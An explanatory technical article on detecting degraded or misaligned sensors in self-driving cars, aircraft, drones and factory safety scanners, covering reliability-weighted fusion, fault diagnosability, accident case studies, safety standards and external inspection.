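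For training, the researchers artificially damaged camera images in eight ways and lidar scans in five. For each damaged frame, they kept a map of the severity at every pixel, from 0 (untouched) to 1 (destroyed). Networks learned to predict a corresponding unreliability value *V* for each part of the scene. The fusion stage multiplies the data from each part by exp(−η*V*), where η is a learned constant, so the data's weight shrinks quickly as *V* grows. A second factor divides the overall weight between the camera and the lidar.

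The tests ran in the driving simulator CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 kilometres, with damage in every frame. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions, running red lights and other infractions.

| Method | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | not applicable |
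| Both sensors, equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser (learned fusion, no reliability estimate) | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| Fusion weighted by reliability | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

These results give both sides of the camera-only dispute some support. With equal weights, a damaged camera combined with a healthy lidar scored slightly lower than the damaged camera alone, which is the danger Musk describes. However, learned fusion roughly doubled the score, and weighting by reliability raised it further. Scores varied by about 5 to 7 points across three runs, so the small differences in the table mean little. The results do not compare a healthy camera alone with a healthy camera and a damaged lidar, the comparison that would bear most directly on Tesla's choice.

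The reliability estimates can miss damage. Twelve of the thirteen kinds of damage raised the unreliability value to at least 3.2 times its normal level, but a colour shift raised it only to 1.1 times. The colour shift was mild (11 per cent on the severity scale), although false lidar echoes at 18 per cent produced a clear reaction. Tao and colleagues suspect that the network is largely insensitive to colour changes, but they did not test whether this affects the driving. It might matter at traffic lights, where a lidar cannot check the camera because it cannot detect whether a light is red or green.

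A complete loss of the lidar signal reduced trust in the lidar by 0.47, but a complete loss of the camera signal reduced trust in the camera by only 0.11. As the researchers degraded both sensors further, trust in the camera kept growing even though its images were getting worse. They attribute this to the lidar's unreliability estimates, which rise much further than the camera's for comparable damage. A fusion system can therefore favour the sensor whose fault indicator reacts less. For a total loss, the researchers recommend a separate signal of sensor health or a fallback.

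The tests were all run in simulation, and none of the thirteen faults was a camera or lidar rotated out of position. The damage was also present for the whole route, so the tests don't show how the weights would respond to a sensor that declines over months. The system does produce an overall uncertainty value that rises with severe damage and could trigger a warning.

### How many faults the tests can identify

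In the late 1960s, computer engineers developed a mathematical theory of whether comparisons can identify the faulty part in a machine with many processors. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapted this theory to self-driving cars.

The original model has *n* units, and each tests some of the others by comparing results. A test gives 0 if the results agree and 1 if they don't. Healthy units always test correctly, but a faulty unit's tests can give either result. The task is to work out from the list of 0s and 1s which units are faulty. A system is *k*-diagnosable if this is always possible when at most *k* units are faulty.

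The best-known condition is that healthy units must be in the majority, so *n* must be at least 2*k* + 1. Suppose instead that there are only 2*k* units, in two groups of *k*, and that all tests within each group give 0 and all tests between the groups give 1. The first group may be healthy and the second faulty, with the faulty units wrongly passing one another. The reverse would produce the same results, so the results can't show which group is faulty. Adding one more healthy unit removes this ambiguity.

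Identifying one faulty sensor takes at least three sensors, and identifying two takes five. If two of three sensors are faulty, the outcome depends on how they fail. If all three readings differ, the machine can detect a fault but can't tell which sensors are causing it. If the two faulty sensors agree with each other, the comparison wrongly identifies the healthy one as faulty.

A healthy majority is necessary but not sufficient to identify *k* faults. At least *k* other units must also test each unit, and large enough groups of units must test enough units outside the group. Antonante and colleagues illustrate this with five units in a ring, where each unit tests only the next and unit 5 tests unit 1. Five units are enough for a healthy majority when two are faulty, but this ring can identify only one fault. Suppose that unit 5's test of unit 1 and unit 2's test of unit 3 fail, while the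 other three tests pass. Units 1 and 3 may be faulty, but the same results could occur if units 1 and 2 were faulty and unit 2 wrongly failed unit 3. If every unit tested all the others, the five could identify any two faults.

Unlike a rack of identical processors, a car has parts that produce different kinds of output. The 2022 framework therefore represents each software module (such as a lidar-based obstacle detector) and each output (such as its list of obstacles) separately. A test might compare the camera's obstacles with the lidar's, or the current position with the one predicted from the last position and the measured motion. Together, the modules, outputs and tests form a diagnostic graph. One algorithm looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the failed tests. Others use probabilities or a neural network trained on examples.

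Antonante and colleagues tested the monitors in a driving simulator running Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, and found that they detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident in realistic scenarios. The monitors typically took less than 5 milliseconds. The work focused on modules that run correctly but give wrong results, such as a detector that overlooks an obstacle, so it is only indirect evidence about worn sensors.

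Counting modules can make a car look better protected than it is. In the 2020 paper's example of a positioning system, three modules estimate the car's motion, using lidar, cameras and an inertial sensor. Two more estimate its position, one from satellite signals and one by matching the lidar scan to a map. The five modules rely on only four sensors, because the lidar feeds two of them. One degraded lidar can therefore corrupt two outputs at once, which must be treated as two faults in the mathematics.

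*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method intended to work without spare sensors. The program predicts how a set of reliability checks would turn out under each suspected fault, for example how many landmarks a damaged camera would still find. It then compares the predictions with the actual results and updates the probability of each fault. If two explanations remain equally likely, it chooses a manoeuvre that should produce different results under each. In the paper's example, a space robot exploring an asteroid turns its camera to distinguish a damaged sensor from a surface with few features. The method assumes that only one fault is present at a time, which is most doubtful when sensors have aged under the same conditions.

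### How likely two faults are at once

The majority rule gives the number of faults a system can handle but not how likely they are. In a hypothetical example, each of three sensors has a 5 per cent chance of degrading each year. If the faults are independent and nobody checks for them until the end of the year, the chance that at least two sensors are bad by then is about 0.7 per cent. Daily checks that found and fixed every fault would cut that chance to about 0.002 per cent a year, because two sensors would have to degrade on the same day.

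If a tenth of the faults have a cause that affects all three sensors together, the chance of such an event is 0.5 per cent a year (a tenth of 5 per cent), about 250 times the risk that remains with daily checks. Comparing the sensors with one another more often doesn't reduce this risk, because they go wrong together. For well-maintained equipment, the safety of a voting system therefore depends mainly on how rare these shared causes are.

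Three accidents show how such causes arise, though none involved slow wear. In the Airbus crash near Perpignan, two sensors froze within about two minutes, although the water responsible had been inside them for three days. The B-2 bomber on Guam took off with a lasting calibration error introduced in a single maintenance step. Amazon's drones misread passing rain. The accidents are evidence about independence and hidden faults, but they do not show whether cross-checks can catch a gradual decline.

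### Perpignan, 2008: two frozen sensors and one working one

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan in southern France, killing all seven people on board. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigator BEA, describes the flight as a check of the aircraft's systems before its return from a lease. Three small vanes near the A320's nose measure the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. The aircraft's computers use this angle to keep pilots from slowing so much that the wings stall and lose much of their lift.

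Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed dust off the aircraft without covering the vanes. According to BEA findings reproduced by Albright (2016), a pilot, water got into vanes 1 and 2 and froze at cruising altitude. Between 15:04 and 15:06, both vanes stopped moving, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. These were normal values for cruising flight, and the monitoring system gave no warning because the vanes had stuck almost simultaneously and at nearly the same angle.

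The *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigator, explains how the flight-control computers in this family of aircraft check the three angles against one another. They reject any source whose angle deviates from the mean of the three by more than a set limit. As long as sources 1 and 2 are both accepted, the computers use only those two in further calculations.

This rule identifies the healthy vane as faulty when the other two are stuck at the same angle. If both stuck vanes read *a* and the working one reads *b*, the mean is (2*a* + *b*)/3. Each stuck vane deviates from the mean by a third of the difference between *a* and *b*, and the working vane deviates by two thirds, so the working vane is always the first to cross the limit as the aircraft slows and the true angle rises. Searching a diagnostic graph for the smallest set of faults would lead to the same wrong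 conclusion, because a single faulty vane would explain the disagreement even though two are actually faulty.

At Perpignan the stall protection never activated, even though vane 3 was working. The crew had decided at short notice to test the protection at about 4,000 feet, although the Airbus manual for such flights specifies 14,000. They let the speed fall and waited for the protection to activate. At 99 knots, vane 3 triggered the stall warning. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the aircraft then rolled and pitched so violently that the airspeed readings diverged, and the computers treated all three air data systems as failed. This switched off the automatic trim and left the horizontal tail surface set fully nose-up. The pilots did not correct it by hand, and the recordings ended 62 seconds after the stall warning began.

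BEA also criticised the improvised test and the crew's lack of training for it, so the frozen vanes are only part of the explanation. It found that a different kind of cross-check had picked up the problem. One computer estimated the aircraft's weight from the angle of attack, while another subtracted the fuel burned from the take-off weight. The results differed, and a display showed the message "CHECK GW", for gross weight, but the crew didn't notice it.

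A plainer warning may or may not have helped. *A320 OEB Blocked AOA probes*, a discussion on the pilots' forum PPRuNe (Meikleour, Denti and colleagues, 2015), debates whether the aircraft should have announced that its vanes disagreed. One contributor thinks it obviously should have. Another replies that when one sensor differs from two, the one is usually wrong, so the message would require no action from crews and would add to the many they already ignore. Taking no action is sensible if the sensors fail independently, but wrong if they share a fault.

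The same failure nearly caused another accident six years later, on 5 November 2014, when vanes 1 and 2 of an A321 carrying 109 people froze as it climbed out of Bilbao in northern Spain. This time, the angle at which they stuck exceeded the computers' safety limit as the aircraft sped up, so the protection pushed the nose down. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute until the captain stopped it by pulling the stick all the way back. During the descent, the computers rejected vane 3, the only one that worked.

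The fault display also listed vane 3. The crew contacted technicians on the ground by text message, who first suggested switching off that vane's data source, but doing so changed nothing. The technicians then looked at the measured angles and realised that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. The crew switched off source 2, which put the flight controls into a mode without this protection, and the aircraft flew normally again. The technicians had found the fault by checking whether the values made physical sense, a check that the vote did not include.

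The danger was known long before 2008. DGAC's *Positionnement simultané à haute incidence des sondes d'incidence* (1991), an order from the French aviation authority, addressed the risk of two A320 vanes sticking at a high angle and forcing the nose down. After the A321 incident, regulators first required an emergency procedure for pilots. In 2017, the US Department of Transportation published a rule that also required airlines to replace certain vanes.

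### Checking a sensor against physics

A vane can also be compared with sensors that work differently. Raab and Fezans (2024), of the German aerospace centre DLR, point out in *Measuring the Angle of Attack* that voting among identical sensors is weakest in steady cruise, where a frozen vane reads the correct value until the aircraft manoeuvres. They calculated the angle of attack in other ways and used the difference from the vane's reading as a residual.

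One method relies on lift. In level flight the wings have to carry the aircraft's weight, and lift depends on the air density, the square of the speed and the angle of attack. Leaving out several smaller terms, the angle is

α ≈ (*nmg*/(*q̄S*) − *C*₀)/*C*₁

where *n* is the load factor (1 in steady level flight), *mg* the weight, *q̄* the dynamic pressure, *S* the wing area, and *C*₀ and *C*₁ constants for the particular aircraft. When the speed halves, *q̄* falls to a quarter and the wings need a much larger angle to carry the same weight. Vanes that stayed near 4 degrees while an aircraft slowed to 99 knots would have produced a large residual, however well they agreed with each other.

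Another method compares the vane with the inertial sensors, which record how the aircraft moves over the ground but not how the air moves. An updraught of 2 metres per second at a cruising speed of 230 metres per second changes the true angle by half a degree but leaves the inertial estimate unchanged. The alarm limit has to allow for wind, so a vane that drifts by a few tenths of a degree may not trigger the alarm. The lift method depends on a good model of the aircraft, which the DLR researchers fitted using more than 360 flight manoeuvres. They examined flights with healthy vanes, including aggressive manoeuvres, to see when the residuals would raise false alarms. These flights don't show how quickly the method would detect a frozen vane.

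Airbus seems to have adopted a similar check. On PPRuNe, Rocket3837 and Fursty Ferret (2023) discuss newer software that compares each vane's angle with the load factor and can reject two vanes frozen at the same wrong value. The account is anonymous, but the method is the right kind of remedy because water in the vanes doesn't affect an accelerometer inside the fuselage.

### Guam, 2008: an error stored as a correction

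A B-2 stealth bomber crashed just after take-off from Andersen Air Force Base on Guam on 23 February 2008. Both pilots ejected, and the loss was about 1.4 billion dollars. The aircraft measured its airspeed and angle of attack with 24 pressure sensors. US Air Force investigators found that moisture in three of them had distorted their readings during calibration.

The calibration treated the distortion as a property of the sensors and stored a correction for it. If moisture raised a reading by *w*, the computers learned to subtract *w*. Heaters dried the sensors before take-off, so the readings were right again, but the computers kept subtracting *w*. The pilots lifted off at a lower speed than their instruments showed. The computers also calculated a false nose-down angle and pitched the aircraft up by about 30 degrees, which made it stall.

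The aircraft crashed even though 21 of its 24 pressure sensors were dry. Pressure varies across an aircraft's skin, so the sensors were not all measuring the same thing, and the dry ones could not simply outvote the three wet ones. Some crews and technicians had known since 2006 that heating the sensors before calibration removed the moisture, but nobody had added this step to the maintenance instructions.

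Of the three accidents, this one has the closest parallel in self-driving cars. Suppose a car automatically recalibrates its camera against its lidar, but the lidar has moved. The residual falls to zero and the alarm stops, but both sensors now point in the wrong direction. Repeated small recalibrations could absorb a slow movement without ever producing a large residual. (A later section covers filters that absorb drift in a similar way.) Keeping the original factory values and limiting the total correction would at least reveal how far the calibration has drifted.

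### Oregon, 2024: rain that looked like the ground

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other in light rain at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. Bloomberg News reported in May 2025, citing documents from the US National Transportation Safety Board, that the rain had caused false lidar readings. A recent software update had made the readings more vulnerable to rain. The software registered the drones as landed and cut the power to their motors while they were still about 60 metres up.

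Amazon's previous model had switches on its underside that confirmed contact with the ground. The MK30 lacked them, and Bloomberg's report linked their removal to the crashes. Amazon called the report misleading and said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another had caused an accident. It also said that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessor and met the regulator's requirements.

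If the software had cut the power only when both the lidar and a switch indicated a landing, each crash would have required a second, unrelated fault, because rain that causes false lidar readings doesn't press a switch. The drone's height, measured by air pressure or satellite positioning, could have provided the same check. Amazon is right that the missing switch did not produce the false readings, and switches can fail too. A switch stuck open, for instance, could keep the propellers turning after a landing.

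Having two drones did not provide any redundancy either, because both had the same sensors and software and were flying in the same rain. Similarly, an operator that compares the cars in its fleet can find one whose camera has slipped, but not a weakness that an update has introduced in all of them.

### Sensors that age together

Slow degradation can also have common causes. Sunlight yellows the covers of cameras that are the same age and use the same plastic, and winter road salt reaches every sensor near the bumper. If all the cameras lose contrast at a similar rate, comparing them shows little change. A lidar or radar is a better reference because it ages differently, but it can't check everything a camera measures, and the comparison has to tolerate larger differences between healthy sensors.

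Gradual faults also stay hidden for longer, which gives a second fault time to develop. In the invented example, two independent faults were about 350 times as likely to coincide when the sensors went unchecked for a year as when they were checked daily. Cross-checks are most useful if they find the first weak sensor while the others are still good enough to identify it. To detect movements that all the sensors share, such as the tilting of a roof frame, the car needs a reference outside the frame. The direction of travel on a straight road can serve for some angles, and a workshop target at a known position can serve for all of them.

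## Sensors that test themselves and stop the machine

A sensor can also carry a reference inside its own housing. Makers of factory safety equipment rely on this instead of using software to assess whether perception is good enough, and they give each sensor only one narrow task.

The main example is the safety laser scanner, a small lidar that guards driverless factory carts and robot cells, the areas where industrial robots work. A rotating mirror sweeps its infrared pulses in a flat fan, often below knee height. An engineer programs a protective field, the area where any object must stop the machine. While the field is clear, the scanner keeps its safety outputs switched on. An object in the field or a power cut switches them off, which stops the machine.

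SICK's *Operating instructions outdoorScan3* (2023), the German manufacturer's manual for its outdoor scanner, explains how large the protective field must be. If a person is assumed to approach at 1.6 metres per second, a machine that takes half a second to stop needs a field of at least 0.8 metres. The engineer then adds an allowance for measuring errors and another 0.85 to 1.2 metres for people reaching over the beam. The scanner can report objects up to 40 metres away for purposes such as switching on a warning light, but SICK limits the protective field to 4 metres.

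Dark clothing probably accounts for much of that difference. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2008), the European version of an earlier edition of the scanner standard IEC 61496-3, requires these scanners to detect a black cylinder that reflects only about 1.8 per cent of the light. A German institute arrived at this value by measuring materials such as black velvet, corduroy and shoe leather. The white test cylinder reflects 80 to 90 per cent. The echo from an object that fills the beam weakens with the square of the distance, so the white cylinder returns as much light as the black one at almost seven times the distance. A scanner with a fading laser may therefore still measure the white walls of a hall correctly but miss a person in black trousers.

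### How a scanner measures dirt on its window

A film of dirt on the scanner that passes a fraction *T* of the light each way reduces the echo to *T*² of its original strength. Since the echo also weakens with the square of the distance, the scanner's maximum range for a given object falls to *T* times its former value. If a clean scanner can just detect black trousers at 5 metres, a film that passes 80 per cent of the light cuts that to 4 metres.

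A typical scanner measures the film on its window by sending small auxiliary light beams through the window and comparing their strength with a value stored when it was clean. SICK's *Operating instructions S3000 Safety laser scanners* (2025), for an indoor model, distinguishes a lower level of dirt, at which the window needs cleaning but operation is "still guaranteed", from a higher level at which operation is no longer guaranteed. SICK says other models display a contamination warning, then shut down if nobody cleans the cover and the dirt continues to build up.

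The gap between the two levels gives staff some lead time. This lead time may last for days in a dusty hall, but a splash of oil can take the sensor past both levels at once.

The measurement covers only the places where the auxiliary beams pass. On the outdoorScan3, these beams are at the base of the cover, where water and dust collect, so the scanner can shut down even when the part it scans through is clean. SICK recommends mounting the scanner upside down so that the dirt falls away. A smear between the auxiliary beams is more dangerous, because it could weaken the echoes from one direction without triggering a warning.

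Scratches can affect the measurement too. Datalogic, another manufacturer, tells users to look for scratches or spots if a "Clean Window" error persists after cleaning. The *SE2L User's Manual*, for an IDEC scanner, warns that an abrasive cleaner may scratch the window and cause a loss of detection.

After fitting a new window, the technician has to calibrate the dirt measurement again. SICK requires this to be done at 10 to 30 °C with a new, spotless window, because the procedure stores the window's condition as "not contaminated". Grease on the window would become part of the reference, much as moisture became part of the B-2's calibration on Guam. SICK warns that the scanner might then fail to detect people.

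### What IEC 61496-3 requires

IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), the current edition of the standard, covers two classes of scanner. In the stricter class, type 3, a scanner must lock itself in its off state within its normal response time if a single fault leaves it unable to detect objects. If the fault only weakens detection, the scanner must lock itself off within 5 seconds. The standard's examples of weakened detection are detecting only larger objects, detecting only more reflective ones, and measuring objects' positions less accurately.

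Five seconds is short compared with the detection times of the monitors in the previous sections, but a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 8 metres in that time, twice the length of the outdoorScan3's protective field. The rule therefore allows a small risk that someone arrives in the seconds between a fault and its detection. The 2025 edition extended the shortest detection deadline for the simpler type 2 scanners, which rely on periodic tests, from 5 seconds to 1 minute. These scanners must also run a test every time they start up.

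A scanner can test its laser, mirror and receiver together by measuring a reference object inside its housing on every turn of the mirror. If the echo from this object weakens or its measured distance changes, something in the scanner has aged or moved. The object lies outside the protective field, so the test doesn't interrupt the scanner's work.

The 2008 edition, since withdrawn, lists causes of gradual decline that must not push detection below the specified limits: ageing components, loose optical parts, vibration, and dirt or condensation on the window. If an electronic fault is harmless with a clean window but causes a loss of detection with a dirty one, CENELEC counts the fault and the dirt together as a single fault, and the scanner must react to it. This is stricter than testing each fault in a new device.

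Laboratories simulate an evenly dirty window by placing a foil over it. The foil makes the test repeatable, unlike the images of real soiling in earlier sections, but real dirt is often patchy. The edition also requires a fault-free scanner to detect the test cylinders with a probability of at least 1 − 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which allows about one miss in 3.4 million attempts. This figure covers random measurement errors but not the chance of a fault.

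IEC excludes outdoor use from the standard, and the S3000 may not work outdoors either. BSI's *Safety of machinery* (IEC TS 62998) sets out general requirements for sensors that a product standard does not fully cover. According to Vision Systems Design's *Safety laser scanner from SICK designed for outdoor applications*, the outdoorScan3 meets that specification and stops the machine when fog reduces visibility below 50 metres. The indoor standard's drafting group recommends that independent experts review each design, and considers a scanner unsuitable for safety use if the reviewers cannot establish a high level of confidence.

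### Diagnostic coverage and the time between full tests

No self-test finds every fault, so engineers combine two measures. Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that the automatic tests detect. The interval *T* is the time between full tests, in which a person checks the whole safety function. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, those the automatic tests miss occur at a rate of (1 − DC) × λ.

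Immediately after a full test, the chance of a hidden failure is zero. It then rises almost in a straight line to (1 − DC) × λ × *T* just before the next one. The average is half of that:

average chance that a hidden failure is present ≈ (1 − DC) × λ × *T* / 2

With 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour (one in about 11 years of continuous operation), 90 per cent coverage and a yearly test, the result is 0.1 × 0.00001 × 8,760 / 2, or about 0.4 per cent. With 99 per cent coverage it is about 0.04 per cent.

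| Time between full tests | No automatic tests | 90 per cent coverage | 99 per cent coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 4.4% | 0.44% | 0.044% |
| One month | 0.37% | 0.037% | 0.0037% |

In this example, monthly full tests with 90 per cent coverage do slightly better than yearly tests with 99 per cent. People can therefore make up for weaker self-tests if their checks are thorough. SICK requires authorised staff to check its S3000 scanner every month. They look for loose screws and damage, interrupt the protective field at several points while the machine is running, and confirm that it stops.

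The formula assumes that the full test finds every remaining failure. However, if a technician tests a scanner by putting a leg in light-coloured trousers into the field, the scanner may react correctly even though it would miss black trousers. A black test cylinder at the far edge of the field is a better check because it tests the scanner where its reserve is smallest. The formula also assumes that the machine stops as soon as a self-test detects a fault. If the machine keeps running because somebody has postponed the repair, the fault remains dangerous even though it has been detected.

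### Why wear and dirt do not fit the formula

A constant failure rate means that a five-year-old scanner is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. That assumption is reasonable for many electronic parts in mid-life, which fail more or less at random, but not for a bearing that wears out or a plastic cover that yellows, because the damage accumulates.

Suppose that the cumulative risk of a wear failure grows with the cube of a part's age, and that the part is never replaced. If the risk in the first year is 1 unit, it is 7 in the second, 19 in the third, 37 in the fourth and 61 in the fifth. The total is 125 units, so a constant rate fitted to the five years would be 25 a year. That would overstate the first year's risk by a factor of 25 and understate the fifth year's by more than half. A yearly test can confirm that the part still works, but it does not reset the risk to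 its first-year level.

Dirt buildup depends more on the surroundings than on operating hours. A scanner near a grinding machine may need cleaning every week, while an identical one in a clean warehouse may go months without it. Cleaning resets the buildup, except for dirt that does not come off. Dust from one machine can also reach all the nearby scanners in the same week, so their failures are not independent.

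Diagnostic coverage can be misleading for similar reasons. Suppose the self-tests detect 99 per cent of the dangerous faults inside a scanner but never detect a bent bracket. If bent brackets make up 5 per cent of all dangerous failures, the true coverage is only about 94 per cent. About 6 per cent of dangerous failures then go undetected, rather than 1 per cent, and the yearly example in the table rises from 0.044 to 0.26 per cent.

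Any quoted coverage therefore depends on the list of faults used to calculate it. The formula is still useful for comparing electronic designs and choosing test intervals, but parts that wear out need a replacement date, and the cleaning schedule has to be based on measurements at the site.

### Washers, wipers, heaters and coatings

Automatic cleaning can remove dirt before it forces a stop. SICK's *Operating instructions airWiper* (2023) describes a ring of nozzles that blows compressed air over the cover of the outdoorScan3 scanner. A contamination warning can trigger two cleaning steps of 0.6 seconds each. If the scanner has already shut down, the system runs four steps of 0.8 seconds each. The operator can also define a sensitive warning field that detects droplets before they disturb the protective field, and use it to trigger cleaning.

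According to SICK, cleaning usually reaches its best result within ten steps of 0.8 seconds each, so within 8 seconds. Further steps mainly waste air, so the controller should stop after a set number. The airWiper removes water but not the residue that dirty water leaves when it dries, so cleaning early works better than cleaning thoroughly later. The nozzles also need care, because dirt and road salt can clog or corrode them.

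Comparing the scanner's own contamination values before and after a cleaning cycle shows how much the cleaning helped. Developers of cars and trucks fit cameras and lidars with water jets, air nozzles, small wipers and heaters, but there are far fewer independent measurements of how well these devices restore a sensor's performance than descriptions of the devices. Test results depend on the type of dirt used, because fresh water is easy to blow away, but dried mud, tar and insect remains need liquid or rubbing.

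Each method has side effects. A washer runs out of fluid and can leave a film that freezes. A wiper removes more stubborn dirt but drags grit across the surface and may scratch it. Heaters clear ice and condensation without touching the cover. SICK recommends them for both, because scraping ice off can damage the plastic. But heat also dries dirty water on the cover, leaving a residue.

Water-repellent coatings make water gather into beads that roll off or blow away, helped by the airflow at motorway speed. When the vehicle stands still, the beads may stay in place and bend light like small lenses, so a coated cover can temporarily be worse than one with an even film of water. Grit, sunlight, detergents and wiper strokes gradually wear the coating away, often in patches.

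Neither a camera image nor a dirt sensor shows that a coating has worn until it rains, because the dry cover looks the same and lets through as much light as before. Deliberately wetting the cover can reveal the wear sooner. In SICK's regular check of the airWiper, a technician sprays tap water on the cover, starts the air jets and watches whether the droplets clear evenly. A car could do something similar with its own washer and compare how quickly the image recovers from one month to the next.

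### When stopping is dangerous

A factory cart moving at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 1 metre per second squared stops in 1.5 seconds, after about 1.1 metres. Other vehicles in the aisle move equally slowly and have their own scanners, so a needless stop wastes time but seldom endangers anyone. The scanner can therefore stop the cart at every doubtful result.

A car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour and braking at a moderate 3 metres per second squared takes 11 seconds and 185 metres to stop. It has to keep steering for the whole distance, possibly with the sensor that has just failed its test, and it stops in a lane of fast traffic. The controlled stop on the shoulder that Xia and colleagues mention is safer, but it relies even more on the remaining sensors.

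Cutting power to the motors puts a cart into a safe state, but it made two Amazon drones fall in Oregon. A drone has to land to reach a safe state, and it needs a reliable height measurement to do so. It therefore needs another height sensor in case the first fails its test.

These machines can still use self-testing sensors, but a failed test must trigger something other than an immediate stop. The lower of a scanner's two dirt levels is a useful model because it gives a warning while the sensor still works. If the next motorway exit is 10 kilometres away and the car slows to 80 kilometres per hour, the warning has to come at least 7.5 minutes before the sensor becomes unusable. That much warning is easy to give for a film that takes weeks to form but impossible for a splash of mud, so the car also needs a second sensor that can take over at once.

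### Frequent stops and bypassed scanners

Outdoor scanners stop the machine for rain, snow, insects and leaves as well as for people. SICK expects the outdoorScan3, with suitable settings, to be available 99 per cent of the time in up to 10 millimetres of rain per hour, in moderate snow, or in fog with at least 50 metres of visibility. The figure comes from a simulation based on real measurements. In such weather, the scanner would be unavailable for 1 per cent of a 16-hour working day, or almost 10 minutes. If each interruption lasted 10 seconds, the machine would stop nearly 60 times.

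Workers who often have to restart a machine have a strong reason to bypass the scanner. SICK suggests smaller protective fields, repeated measurements before the scanner reacts, or a second monitoring system that takes over. Where the rules permit, it also suggests a manual bypass while a trained person watches the machine. Allowing this is more realistic than assuming that nobody will bypass the scanner, but it relies on that person to notice hazards in weather that also makes it hard for people to see.

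Unofficial bypasses are harder to control. An object within 50 millimetres of the outdoorScan3's cover may block the scanner's view without registering as an obstacle. The scanner switches off if it detects nothing within its measuring range for a long time, because someone may have tampered with it. This protection would cause needless stops on a large, empty yard, so users can turn it off, but then they have to check regularly for objects close to the cover.

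Cleaning the scanner also helps, because fewer false stops give people less reason to bypass it. An extremely cautious self-test can make a machine less safe than a slightly more tolerant one would, because people may switch it off.

### What a clean window leaves unchecked

The factory approach works partly because the scanner doesn't have to identify objects. It stops the machine when anything large enough is in the protective field, whether a person or a cardboard box. IEC explicitly leaves complex classification out of the standard. A car, however, has to tell a pedestrian from a plastic bag and predict what the pedestrian will do. Even when a clean window lets light reach the camera, the software may still fail to recognise the pedestrian in the image.

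Even a scanner with a clean window and working electronics can monitor the wrong area if its bracket tilts. Suppose the scanner is mounted 30 centimetres above the floor and has a 4-metre field. If it tilts down by 5 degrees, its beams reach the floor after 3.4 metres. The scanner then detects the floor as an obstacle and stops the cart, so somebody will notice. If it tilts up by 5 degrees, the beams are 65 centimetres above the floor at 4 metres and pass over a person lying there. The fault stays hidden because the cart keeps running normally.

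An S3000 scanner in a fixed position can monitor a reference contour, such as the outline of a wall or floor. If the scanner turns, the measured outline shifts and the scanner switches off its outputs. The contour provides an outside reference, which a comparison between two sensors on the same frame lacks. A scanner on a moving vehicle has no constant outline to compare with, so SICK's monthly check includes the scanner's alignment and whether the moving vehicle stops at the edge of its protective field.

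Users can also program a scanner's detection zone with the wrong dimensions. DGUV, the umbrella organisation of Germany's statutory accident insurers, studied scanners on mobile machines because this sometimes happened. A self-test cannot find the error, since the scanner correctly monitors the zone it has been given.

Few public accident reports list a dirty or misaligned safety scanner as a cause. Reports on industrial robots more often describe someone who was inside the cell for repairs or programming while the robot could still move. The scarcity of reports about scanners is consistent with the scanners working well, but it is weak evidence that they do. A scanner that stops a cart in time produces no accident report, and after a collision somebody may wipe the window or straighten the bracket before an investigator measures either. Records of contamination warnings, failed monthly checks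 and bypasses would give a better estimate of how often the protection is missing, but they mostly stay with the companies that run the machines.

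## Checks from outside by operators, inspectors and fleet data

A scanner on a bent bracket can pass all its self-tests because nothing inside it is broken. Many safety engineers, vehicle inspectors and repair researchers conclude from such faults that a machine's own checks of its sensors can't be final. Its software relies on the sensors' own readings and a stored calibration that may be out of date, so someone outside the machine has to compare the readings with a known reference.

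Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, bases this view on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a machine is safe enough to use. Any claim about self-monitoring, such as that the car will detect a misaligned camera before the fault causes harm, needs evidence like every other claim in the safety case. Tests before launch support the claim for a new car, but they are weak evidence about the same car after five winters and a new windscreen. Koopman (2021) therefore recommends safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the claims still hold in service, such as how often several sensors fail together and how often maintenance and inspections are defective.

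If a safety case assumes that one repair in 1,000 leaves a sensor misaligned, but spot checks find one in 50, its argument has failed even if no car has crashed yet. The cars' logs can't be used to measure this rate because they leave out the misalignments that the monitors missed. Claims that sensors fail independently have the same problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) suggests supporting these claims with a report on every sensor failure in a million miles of city driving, but such a report can include only the failures that somebody noticed.

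*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) argues that removing the human driver greatly widens the range of safety concerns. Drivers make many informal checks, such as noticing an odd noise, a jerk or a dirty windscreen. *A Method towards the Systematic Architecting of Functionally Safe Automated Driving* (2019) sets out a design procedure in which engineers list the checks that drivers now make for hidden faults. Someone or something must still make these checks when there is no driver.

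### What remote operators see

Robotaxi and robot-truck companies employ remote staff, but mostly to answer questions. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers how they use these staff. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that Aurora's specialists respond only when a truck sends a request, and that they can't drive it. Waymo wrote that its agents do not continuously monitor any vehicle. Tesla's staff watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them. As a last resort, they can drive the car at up to 10 miles per hour.

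This arrangement works for a blocked road but not for a hidden failure, because the car's software sends a request only after it has recognised a problem.

Even when a request comes in, the agent's information comes largely from the car's own sensors. Motional's agents can access only the exterior sensors and cameras, and Zoox's can see what the driving system perceives and what it plans to do. A person will easily recognise mud on a lens, but the 25-pixel shift from a camera turned by one degree would be only about 5 millimetres on a picture half a metre wide. The agent might notice the shift if the screen also showed lidar points drawn over the image, but the agent usually looks at the screen for only a few seconds and doesn't know what that camera's picture looked like a year ago.

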